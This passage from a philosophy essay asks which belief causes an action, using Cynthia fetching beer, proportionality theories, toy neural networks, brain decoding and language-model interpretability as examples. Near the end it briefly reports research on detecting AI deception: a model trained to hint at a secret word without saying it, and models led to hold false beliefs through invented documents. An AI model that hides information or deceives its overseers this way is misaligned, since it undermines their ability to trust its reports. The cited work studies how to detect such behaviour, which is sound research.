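But Alice can lose one of her reasons and keep the other. If her assistant calls in sick, she still has e-mail to send. Likewise, nothing Clouseau believes about the hotel entails anything about the train. Cynthia's beliefs, by contrast, are nested. "There's Lucky Lager in the fridge door" entails "there's beer in the fridge", given that Lucky Lager is a beer. She can't give up the belief about beer and keep the one about Lucky Lager unless she gets confused about what Lucky Lager is.

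Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raises a similar point about forgetting. Ramsey and colleagues think a man named Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan changes the example so that Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. She argues that he has then also forgotten that he unplugged something, so he has lost more than one belief. This goes slightly too far, because Henry might remember unplugging something but not what it was. But he couldn't remember unplugging the phone without also remembering that he unplugged something.

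We can also get evidence about Alice and Clouseau that we can't get about Cynthia. Alice might send her e-mail and go home without looking for her assistant. If we asked Clouseau how he knew, he might mention only the train. But if Cynthia tells us she got up because there's Lucky Lager in the door, that doesn't rule out a belief about beer, since she has told us where some beer is.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, observes that we often describe a single perception in several ways, saying that a woman saw the boat, saw that it was a boat, saw it approaching, or saw that it was approaching. We have no reason to think she had a different visual image for each description. He thinks that reports of belief are similar, and that when we explain what someone did, we assume some causal connection between her mind and her action without specifying its path.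 This seems right about Cynthia but less plausible about Alice, because if she tells her assistant "I came in just to see you" when she really came for the e-mail, she has said something false.

So our intuition about Alice does not automatically extend to Cynthia. It would if Cynthia had one inner sentence about beer and another about Lucky Lager, because either could then be active while the other was idle. But representationalists and their critics disagree about whether she has two such sentences.

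### Red or scarlet?

Even if two contents are nested, one of them may explain an action better. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should include what made the difference to its effect and nothing more, a principle called proportionality. James Woodward retells Yablo's main example in *Proportionality* (2021). A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at all red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Saying that she pecked because the target was colored would be too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one.

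Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. According to his principle, something causes an effect only if

- none of its parts screens it off, and
- it screens off everything that has it as a part.

He uses "part" in a special sense. Being red is part of being scarlet because being scarlet is one way of being red, and driving home is part of speeding home for the same reason. The target's redness screens off its scarletness, since Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target, but its being colored does not screen off its redness.

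Yablo adds that a whole does not preempt its parts. If a pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, nobody would conclude that the redness of a crimson target made no difference. Alice can want to send e-mail and yet go to the office only because of her other desire, but a target's crimson color can't make the pigeon peck without its redness playing a part. If Cynthia's beliefs about beer and Lucky Lager are related as red and crimson are, the specific belief can't preempt the vague one. This supports the view that "she went because she believed there was beer in the fridge" can be true even if the representation she retrieved was about Lucky Lager.

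### Changing what Cynthia believes

Suppose Cynthia likes all brands of beer equally. The table gives what she would have done if she had believed something else.

| What Cynthia believes | Gets up? | Goes to the fridge? | Reaches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Lager in the fridge door (actual) | yes | yes | the door |
| Pabst in the fridge door | yes | yes | the door |
| Lucky Lager on the main shelf | yes | yes | the main shelf |
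| Beer only in the hall closet | yes | no | the closet |
| No beer in the apartment | no | no | nothing |

The brand makes no difference to anything in the table. The shelf affects where she reaches, but not whether she goes to the fridge. So by Yablo's principle, she went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, and she reached for the door because she believed there was beer in the door. A still vaguer belief, that there was beer somewhere in the apartment, best explains why she left the couch, since she would have gotten up for beer in the closet too. Her belief that the beer was Lucky Lager explains none of these actions, though it would help explain why she frowned if she found Pabst.

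The answers also depend on what Cynthia likes. If she would cross the room for a Lucky Lager but not for a Pabst, the second row changes to "no", and the belief that explains her trip is that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge.

Proportionality can favor contents much vaguer than any we would normally mention. Cynthia would presumably also go to the fridge if she believed it held an equally good cider, or a hundred-dollar bill. Her belief that there's something in the fridge worth getting up for therefore screens off her belief that there's beer in it. We could avoid this result by describing her action as going to the fridge *for a beer*, but then the explanation would mention beer because we had included it in our description of the action.

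The test also assumes there is a fact about what Cynthia would have believed instead. Suppose she had believed there was beer in the fridge but not that there was Lucky Lager in the door. She would have gone if she had believed there was Pabst in the door, but she might have stayed where she was if she had believed there was only a can of nonalcoholic beer that a guest left behind. In some cases neither alternative may be closer to what she actually believed, and then it may be indeterminate whether the vague belief screens off the specific one.

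### False explanations and incomplete ones

Woodward develops proportionality within an interventionist theory of causation, in which a causal claim describes how the effect would change if we intervened on the cause, changing it from outside without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome. The claim "Sophie pecked because the target was colored" is therefore false, because it implies that she would peck at a blue target. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" isn't false, but it omits the fact that other shades of red would also have made her peck. Woodward treats omission as a matter of degree, so the claim about scarlet is a poorer explanation than the claim about red.

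He agrees here with Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who criticized stricter versions of the principle in 2012. Suppose a quantity Y depends on X, and Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, its being 3 seems to have caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same result. Likewise, it can be true that Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the door, even though she would also have gone for Pabst on the main shelf.

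Schwitzgebel imagines a scientist who says it is wrong to explain Cynthia's trip by a belief about beer, because the belief was really about Lucky Lager. This scientist is therefore mistaken on both Woodward's account and Yablo's. Woodward can accept both explanations and prefer the one about beer. For Yablo, the explanation about beer is true, and the scientist has replaced it with a false one.

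But Woodward's version doesn't always favor the vaguer content. The complete table omits less than "she believed there was beer in the fridge", because it also shows what would send her to the closet. The table is also more explanatory by the measure in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023), which ranks one generalization above another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

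Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, supplements proportionality with what he calls conditional irrelevance. Once we know that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, the brand and the shelf make no further difference to whether she goes there. We may therefore leave them out, but we don't have to. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that interventionists either have no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones, or end up recommending explanations so high-level that they are almost empty. One such explanation would be that Cynthia was in a state that tends to send people to the fridge. This is true in every row where she goes, but nobody would learn anything from it.

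Thomas Bontly has suggested that our preference for proportional causes comes from how we use language. If a friend tells us that Cynthia went to the fridge because she thought there was Lucky Lager in it, we assume the brand mattered because the friend mentioned it. The preference would then be evidence about conversation rather than causation. Experiments might help, but Woodward knew of only one relevant series, by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng in 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influence people's causal judgments. As far as he knew in 2021, nobody had asked people whether Sophie pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet.

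In a reply to Christopher Hitchcock under *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward explains that proportionality concerns the dependencies relevant to "some specified effect". So the best level of detail depends on what we are trying to explain. Someone asking why Cynthia went to the fridge and not the closet needs a different answer from someone asking why she didn't stay on the couch. Two people can answer these questions by citing different beliefs without disagreeing. Once we have chosen a contrast, though, what Cynthia would have done is a fact about her, so the answers aren't just a matter of taste. This partly supports Schwitzgebel's comparison with World War I, where historians can also give different good answers depending on what they want to explain.

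### Temperature and the cracked flask

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguish between what produces an effect and what ensures that something will produce it. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule or other would hit the glass that hard, though the temperature itself didn't strike anything. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. They compare this to computer software, which ensures that suitable electrical events will occur without being one of them.

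Cynthia's belief that there is beer in the fridge could be like the temperature. Perhaps an inner representation of Lucky Lager in the door caused her to walk to the fridge. If she had instead had a representation of Pabst on the main shelf, that would have caused her to go. In either case she believes there is beer in the fridge, and that belief, together with wanting a beer, ensures that she has some state that will take her there. We learn from the program explanation that other representations would have had the same result, which we couldn't learn from a description of the one that was active.

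One of Yablo's examples shows why we need such explanations. He gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think of himself as being in Paris in countless ways, and they may have nothing in common that we could describe without mentioning Paris. To give one explanation of his anxiety that covers them all, we have to cite the belief that he is in Paris. Cynthia can likewise think of the beer by its brand, its usual place or the puzzles in its caps, and these thoughts are alike in being about beer in the fridge.

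Jackson and Pettit's distinction lets a representationalist give up Presence and keep everyday explanations, because a belief can explain an action even if no single representation has exactly its content. Egan defends a similar view, on which everyday psychology treats beliefs as inner causes but assumes nothing about the form they take, and she counts Jackson and Pettit among its supporters. But program explanations don't identify the representation that caused Cynthia to act, just as citing the water's temperature doesn't identify the molecule that broke the glass. If the Specificity thesis is true, there is still a fact about which representation caused her to act.

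Program explanations don't pick out a single level of detail, either. Believing that there's Lucky Lager in the door also ensures that Cynthia has a state that will take her to the fridge, and so does believing that there's something cold there that she would enjoy drinking. We still need something like proportionality to choose between these levels.

### The question Cynthia faces

So far, the best level of detail has depended on what an observer wants to explain. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) proposes that the choice a person faces determines which distinctions matter to her. In one example, a sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in "mt". He can't think of one, but that night he writes home that he "never dreamt" sphinxes were real, and spells the word correctly. If he believed all along that "dreamt" ends in "mt", it is puzzling that he couldn't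 answer the sphinx.

Hoek's solution is that a belief always answers a particular question, and guides a person only when her choice raises that question. When Tom writes his letter, he has to decide how to spell "dreamt", and he has an answer. The sphinx's riddle raises a different question, which words end in "mt", and he has no answer to it.

According to Hoek, a choice raises a question if every complete answer to that question would settle how well each option would turn out. Suppose a beer has a utility of 1 for Cynthia and the walk has a utility of -0.2.

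| Option | Beer in the fridge | No beer in the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the fridge | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stay on the couch | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are the possible answers to "is there beer in the fridge?", so her choice raises that question. Once she opens the fridge, she chooses between reaching for the door and reaching for the main shelf, and how well each option turns out depends on where in the fridge the beer is. The level of detail changes because her options have changed, regardless of who is explaining her actions.

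But as Hoek points out, several questions can fit the same choice. If we divide "beer in the fridge" into one column for Lucky Lager and another for Pabst, both columns contain the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0. So Cynthia's choice also raises the question of which brand of beer, if any, is in the fridge, along with every more detailed version of that question. Her answers to all of them support going.

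We could try to break this tie by choosing the least detailed question that fits, but that question can be too vague or too specific to match the explanation we would naturally give. There is always exactly one such question, which we find by grouping together all the possibilities that agree on the value of each option. If a cider would be worth exactly as much to Cynthia as a beer, the question doesn't distinguish beer from cider. But if a Lucky Lager is worth 1.01 and a Pabst 1, it does distinguish the brands, although she would get up for either.

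Hoek's theory also implies that people believe every part of what they believe, though not everything that follows from it. Someone who believes that Jane's address is 23 Mountain Drive also believes that Jane's street is Mountain Drive, because a complete answer to "what is Jane's address?" includes an answer to "what is Jane's street?". Suppose Cynthia believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door. If this is part of her answer to "which brands of beer are where in the fridge?", she must also believe that there is beer in the fridge, since any complete answer to that question settles whether there is. But if it only answers "is there Lucky Lager in the door?", the belief that there is beer in the fridge isn't part of it, because a "no" to that question would leave open whether there was other beer in the fridge.

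People sometimes fail to make such connections. Hoek cites an experiment in which one group of University of Arizona students estimated the number of murders a year in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median estimates were 200 for Detroit and 100 for the whole state. If Cynthia's beliefs were as poorly connected, she could believe there was Lucky Lager in the door and still not get up when she wanted a beer. Hoek's theory thus allows a vague belief and a specific one to affect behavior differently, though someone who has bought Lucky Lager for years is unlikely to miss the connection.

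In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek connects belief and action too rigidly. They also think his theory, like the ones he wants to replace, credits people with believing too many of the logical consequences of their beliefs, and they propose a more general version. Even if Hoek's own version is correct, Cynthia's choice doesn't single out one belief, because her answers to the vaguer and the more detailed questions can guide her at the same time.

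### Can the best explanation tell us what she retrieved?

A representationalist can't infer that Cynthia retrieved the representation "there's beer in the fridge" just because it best explains her trip. A belief about beer may best explain the trip even if the only representation she retrieved was about Lucky Lager in the door. Similarly, the scarlet target's being red explains why Sophie pecked because of what she would have done with other targets, even though the target contains no ingredient of redness separate from its scarlet paint.

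Suppose again that there are two versions of Cynthia on the couch, one who retrieves "there's beer in the fridge" and one who retrieves "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door". Both can match every response in the table of what she would have done. Proportionality therefore gives the same explanation of both trips, although different representations caused them.

Alice's case shows this even more clearly. Suppose she would have gone to the office for either reason alone, but not if she had neither. This is true whether she went for the e-mail, for her assistant, or for both. Here Yablo's principle favors something like "she believed there was something at the office worth going in for", a belief that would have led her there whichever reason she had. That explanation is true and useful, but it leaves open which of her two reasons moved her.

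We may learn a little more by watching what someone does when a specific belief turns out to be false. Yablo borrows an example from Timothy Williamson about a person digging for gold in a mine. If she believes the mine contains gold only because she thinks there is gold at one spot, she may well give up when she finds none there. If she has other evidence, she has a reason to keep digging. Similarly, if Cynthia opens the fridge, sees that the door is empty and goes back to the couch, this suggests that her belief about the fridge depended on her belief about the door. If she moves the ketchup to look behind it, she probably had some other reason to think there was beer in the fridge. But she may have thought of that reason while she was on the couch, or only when she saw the empty door.

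## Would looking inside the believer settle the content?

If Cynthia's behavior and the best explanation of it both leave open which belief she retrieved, we might find out by looking inside her brain. Nobody knows enough about brains to do this yet, so it helps to start with a system small enough for us to know everything about it.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built such a system to ask whether it contained anything like beliefs. Their Network A is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the signal from each input unit by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and a fixed number called its bias, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The output unit does the same with the values from the hidden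 units. The 64 weights into the hidden units, the four out of them and the five biases make 73 numbers, which determine everything the network does.

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on sixteen sentences, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). A training program adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Each sentence enters the network as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature:

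| Sentence | Animal | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 |

In Ramsey and colleagues' network, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units, six of them shared. So of the 32 weights that carry a signal from the input for one sentence, 24 also carry a signal for the other. No unit or weight stands for a single sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a part in one of the network's answers.

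They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". B's weights differ from A's in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new sentence, as an extra item would if the networks stored sentences as a list. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start from different random weights usually differ in many places even if they learn the same sentences.

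Ramsey and colleagues tested Network A on two sentences that were not among the sixteen it was trained on. It answered "true" to "Cats have legs" and "false" to "Cats have scales". The network computes its answer to "Cats have legs" in the same way as its answer to "Dogs have legs", which was in its training, with one pass through the same weights. A psychologist who timed it would therefore find no delay for the new sentence to support a representationalist's claim that the network stored "Dogs have legs" and derived "Cats have legs". We also can't tell from the 73 numbers how to state what it learned. Its answers fit the descriptions that it learned that cats have legs, that cats are like dogs in these respects, or that furry animals have legs.

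### If memory works like this

Networks like A and B contain none of the separate states that Ramsey and colleagues think everyday psychology takes beliefs to be. So they conclude that if the best theory of human memory describes networks of this kind, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. The view that there are no beliefs is called eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that human memory does work this way, and they call their networks tiny toys. Someone as sure as Fodor that beliefs exist can accept the conditional and treat it as a reason to reject such theories of memory.

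They also point out that countless different networks would give the right answer about dogs and fur, and that these networks have nothing else in common that a theory of networks could describe. This point alone supports a milder conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates with weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it groups unrelated plants. Likewise, people might believe that dogs have fur even if "believes that dogs have fur" is not a useful category for a science of the mind.

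Ramsey and colleagues concede that it would seriously undermine their argument if the network turned out to contain a hidden code with a separate item for each sentence. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where casual inspection wouldn't reveal it. But someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues have no proof that their networks contain nothing similar, but they think their critics must show that this is likely.

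Some critics proposed that the code lies in the hidden units, where each sentence, such as "Dogs have fur," produces its own pattern of four values. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a pattern lasts only while its sentence is at the input, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all its dispositions depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while the rest are inactive. This is a good reply if we want to know what the network stores. But the Problem of Causal Specification is about what was active in Cynthia while she sat on the couch, and that could be a passing pattern. Egan suggests a similar division, in which the weights explain the beliefs a system has all along and the current pattern explains the ones it is acting on.

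Egan's main objection is that a state can be a cause without being a neat unit at a lower level of description. She compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anemia, which causes the disease even if the chemical structure that makes it up has no special place in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biologists have traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA, but her general point doesn't depend on it. Forster and Saidel went further in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* by offering a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, it stores its representations in a distributed way, yet one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could still ask whether the separately acting parts of that network are really distributed.

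Andy Clark thought we could identify causes without finding separate parts. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialed without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialed without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails whenever a second belief would have caused the same action without the first, as one might have for Inspector Clouseau. The same problem arises with Cynthia. Without her belief about Lucky Lager in the door, she might still have believed there was beer in the fridge and gone to get one. By Clark's test, her belief about Lucky Lager would then not be a cause of her action, even if it was the only one she retrieved.

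In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues that a belief report describes the skills and knowledge of a whole person. Many specialized networks may help Cynthia recognize a bottle, name it and reach for it, and perhaps none of them has a content we would express as "there's beer in the fridge". Clark notes that brain damage can remove one very specific ability and leave related ones intact, which suggests that the brain divides its work in ways our belief reports don't reflect. If he is right, no scan of a single part of Cynthia's brain could show which belief she acted on.

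Clark thinks that networks contain representations of some kind. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complains that Clark never explains which features of a network represent something, or when they begin to. As a network learns to recognize a pattern, its inner activity changes gradually. If it comes to represent the pattern better and better, representing is a matter of degree, which the Discreteness thesis denies. Stich had also come to doubt his earlier conclusion. He thinks that when a theory is badly wrong, there may be no fact about whether it misdescribed real things or described things that don't exist, so "there are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false.

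### Sentences from a brain scan

In mice, neuroscientists have found something closer to a separate memory than Ramsey and colleagues' networks would lead us to expect. In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labeled brain cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box where they received shocks. When the researchers later used light to switch those cells on, the mice froze in a different box, where they had never been shocked. The cells seem to carry a memory that can be active on its own. But we could put that memory into words as "that box is dangerous", "I got a shock there" or just "danger", and the freezing fits all three.

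Researchers can now produce whole sentences from people's brain activity. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned volunteers for sixteen hours each while they listened to stories. For each listener, they built a model that predicted the brain activity a given series of words would produce. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to generate several possible continuations of a sentence, and the listener's model predicted the brain activity for each. The program kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the scan and extended them.

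In one case, a listener heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the program produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoded sentence gets the gist right but is more specific, because many people without a license have started to learn. We can't conclude that the listener had the more specific thought. The scanner tracks changes in blood flow, which are so slow that more than twenty words can affect a single image. The language model fills in the details with whatever people are likely to say.

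Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) used short videos instead of stories. Other people had captioned the videos, and a language model converted each caption into a list of numbers that reflected its meaning. Horikawa trained a decoder to predict those numbers from the brain activity of six people as they watched. To describe a new video, the program repeatedly changed the words of a draft and kept the changes that brought the draft's numbers closer to the ones decoded from the brain. The descriptions were accurate enough to pick out the right video from 100 about half the time. The method also worked, though less well, when people were only remembering a video.

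Both programs choose a sentence by comparing it with others. Suppose we scanned Cynthia on the couch and scored three sentences by how well they matched her brain activity:

- "There's beer in the fridge": 0.81
- "There's Lucky Lager in the fridge": 0.80
- "There's cold beer in the kitchen": 0.79

The program would print the first sentence, but this would be poor evidence that Cynthia had not been thinking about Lucky Lager. With a little more noise in the scan, it might have printed the second. And if the people who wrote the training captions tended to write "beer" without the brand, the decoder would have learned little about brands, and its sentences would tend to be vague however specific Cynthia's thoughts were.

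Neither study was designed to detect beliefs. The volunteers were hearing, watching or remembering something, and a person can picture a bottle of beer in the fridge without believing one is there.

### Listing what a language model believes

Researchers have much better access to language models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, because they can record every weight and every unit's activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes trying to build a "thought logging" system, which would take a full description of an AI system and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain queen move. Chalmers uses a broad notion of belief and desire that doesn't require a mind, so the project can proceed while philosophers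 argue about whether these systems have one. He says we have only piecemeal logs for people, based largely on behavior.

Chalmers points out that a complete log may be impossible. If a system believes that *p*, it arguably also believes that *p* or *q*, for every *q*, so the list would never end. He suggests listing only the judgments that are active at the time, or only the most important attitudes, or letting people search the log for what they want to know. None of these suggestions would settle Cynthia's case. We couldn't list only her active judgments without already knowing whether the one about Lucky Lager was active. Any ranking of her beliefs by importance would depend on our purposes. And if we searched the log, we might well find entries for both "beer" and "Lucky Lager".

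The existing methods have a similar difficulty with detail. In probing, for example, researchers train a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. Chalmers describes a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to detect whether a given square held a black tile, a white tile or nothing. When they changed the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network uses information about that square. But the researchers had to choose each statement in advance and know when it was true. If we could train one probe on Cynthia for "there's beer in the fridge" and another for "there's Lucky Lager in the door", both might succeed. And if the only beer she ever had was Lucky Lager in the door, both probes would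 learn from the same examples.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the statements in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers notes that just over half of London's boroughs had their own features, and that a larger autoencoder with more training might have found the missing ones. If so, how finely this method divides up a model's concepts depends partly on the autoencoder's size. A small autoencoder might find a feature for beer, and a larger one might add a feature for Lucky Lager for the same model. Chalmers also stresses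 that most features correspond to concepts, not whole statements. If a log showed that the "beer" and "fridge" features were active, we still couldn't tell whether the model took the beer to be in the fridge or missing from it.

Another approach is to translate internal activity into English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the translator had to identify the word. A secret word is a good target because only one answer is right. But for Cynthia's belief, such a translator might answer "yes" to both a question about beer and one about Lucky Lager, and both answers could be accurate.

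### Changing one fact

We can learn more about storage by changing one fact and seeing what else changes. Ramsey and colleagues had this test in mind when they described erasing one sentence from a word processor. If researchers could erase one fact from a distributed network in the same way, they would have found the hidden code.

Chalmers describes the best-known attempt, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activity produced by "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought "Paris" back. This pointed to a layer in the middle of the network. After they edited that layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it.

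But the edits were fragile. When the prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the edited model did not supply the Eiffel Tower. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) concludes that this kind of editing only superficially changes which words go together, and that the changes are inconsistent across different phrasings of the same fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. So even a successful edit may not show where the model stored the original fact.

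*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already specified that a good edit should change the other beliefs that the edited one entails and leave unrelated beliefs alone. The edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should therefore also put it in Italy, but leave the Louvre in Paris.

If we could edit Cynthia's mind in this way, we could find out what she had stored separately without waiting for her to forget something. Suppose we erased "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door". If she still believed there was beer in the fridge, she probably had a separate basis for that belief. If she lost both beliefs, she may have been deriving the vague one from the specific one, or we may have erased more than we meant to, so we would have to try many edits. The results would be better evidence about what she had stored than the response times psychologists can measure. They would not tell us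 which belief she used on a particular evening, but we could find that out if we could also record which parts of her mind were active at the time.

Researchers have since tried to make a model believe a false claim by training it on many invented documents that take the claim for granted. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report that this sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. They add that we still have to find out what the model believes after such training, because we need to check whether it has accepted the claim.

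### A forgotten keycard

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to know what models believe so they can detect deception. A model that makes a false statement is not lying if it believes what it says. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to stop answering as Qwen. In more far-fetched scenarios, it almost always went back to being Gemini as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen really changed what it believed about itself. If they are right, a belief that researchers find in a model in one conversation may be absent in the next.

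Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem of content with a person rather than a machine. A man arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. He might believe that he left it on the bed, in the bedroom, in a cupboard, in his coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere. Smith and colleagues think that many such statements could describe his belief, and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them he believes. They conclude that there may be a limit to how precisely we can specify beliefs, not that beliefs are meaningless.

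Some of these possibilities are easier to settle than they suggest. The card cannot be both on the bed and in the coat pocket, unless the coat is on the bed. If he would go straight to his coat when he got home, he presumably believes that the card is there. If he would search everywhere and not be surprised by where he found it, he has only the vague belief that it is somewhere at home. It is harder to choose, as with Cynthia, between compatible statements such as "in the bedroom" and "on a flat surface somewhere".

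Smith and colleagues are interpretationists about belief. On this view, if two descriptions of the man predict his actions equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. A representationalist will say that they have assumed the answer, and that a look inside the man's head might show that he had stored "in the bedroom" and nothing about flat surfaces. If beliefs are separate items, such a discovery would matter. Schwitzgebel's imaginary brain-o-scope would then have something to detect, and it could distinguish the two versions of Cynthia on the couch, which no amount of watching them could do.

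Even if we looked inside Cynthia and found only one relevant state, with no separate part for the brand, we would still have to put its content into words. Chalmers says that theories of content usually appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. In Cynthia's apartment, the only beer is Lucky Lager, and it is always in the fridge door. Her state therefore carries information equally well about beer in the fridge and about Lucky Lager in the door, and it sends her to the same place under either description. We could put a Pabst in the door, let her see it, and check whether she goes into the same state. If she does, "beer" is the better word, and if she doesn't, "Lucky Lager" is. But the new state might be only partly the same, with most of the same cells active but more weakly. We could then describe every cell in her brain and still have no reason to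 prefer either description of her belief.

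## Do beliefs understood as dispositions or interpretations avoid the problem?

Perhaps we don't have to choose between "beer" and "Lucky Lager" when we describe Cynthia's belief. Dispositionalists define belief by how a person tends to act, feel and reason, and interpretationists define it by how we could correctly interpret that person. On both views, Cynthia can believe that there is beer in the fridge and that there is Lucky Lager in the door, and neither has to be a separate item in her mind.

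### One person, two stereotypes

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the cluster of dispositions we associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. It includes behavioral dispositions, phenomenal dispositions (to have certain conscious experiences) and cognitive dispositions (to make inferences and undergo other mental changes). He finds an early version of the idea in Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters.

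The table gives part of the stereotype for each of two beliefs about Cynthia's fridge.

| Kind | Disposition | "Beer in the fridge" | "Lucky Lager in the door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Go to the fridge if she wants a beer | yes | yes |
| Behavioral | Reach for the door first | no | yes |
| Phenomenal | Feel surprised if the fridge holds no beer | yes | yes |
| Phenomenal | Feel surprised if the only beer is Pabst | no | yes |
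| Cognitive | Conclude that there is beer in the apartment | yes | yes |
| Cognitive | Conclude that the door isn't empty | no | yes |

A "no" means only that the stereotype doesn't include the disposition, not that the two conflict. Cynthia has all six dispositions, so she matches both stereotypes and has both beliefs.

Someone can fit one of the two stereotypes without fully fitting the other. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. He would go to the fridge for a Budweiser, but he would tell a guest who asked for a beer that he had none. Schwitzgebel thinks Joe is somewhere between believing and not believing that there is beer in his fridge. So when we learn that Cynthia has both beliefs, we learn that she makes a connection that Joe doesn't.

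On this account, a person believes something if she matches the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is essential. If Joe hid his beer from guests just because he was stingy, he would still believe it was there, because the stereotype describes what people do when nothing interferes. How close a match we require also depends on why we are asking. Suppose a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict her score on a quiz about dates, we can say she believes it. We might not say so in other conversations, even though nothing in her mind has changed.

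Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists have trouble with partial matches, and calls this the Problem of Indiscrete Belief. In one of his examples, Ellen sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she speaks Spanish, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine if the anarchist is a man. We can predict what she would say in a debate by assuming she believes that all of them are feminine, but we can better predict how she would speak Spanish by assuming she believes that most of them are. A representationalist can say that Ellen stores the rule and the exceptions separately and doesn't always retrieve both. Schwitzgebel would accept that this might explain her dispositions, but he thinks that once we have described them fully, nothing is left to discover about what she believes.

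He compares Cynthia's dispositions to a complex shape that we can sketch in more or less detail. A square is also a rectangle and a four-sided figure, and nobody asks which of the three it really is. But a square has an exact size, and Cynthia's dispositions may likewise have one most exact description. This would be a long list of dispositions, perhaps including that she would be mildly surprised by a Pabst, more surprised by an empty door, and indifferent to whether there were three bottles or four. It need not correspond to any single sentence of the form "Cynthia believes that...".

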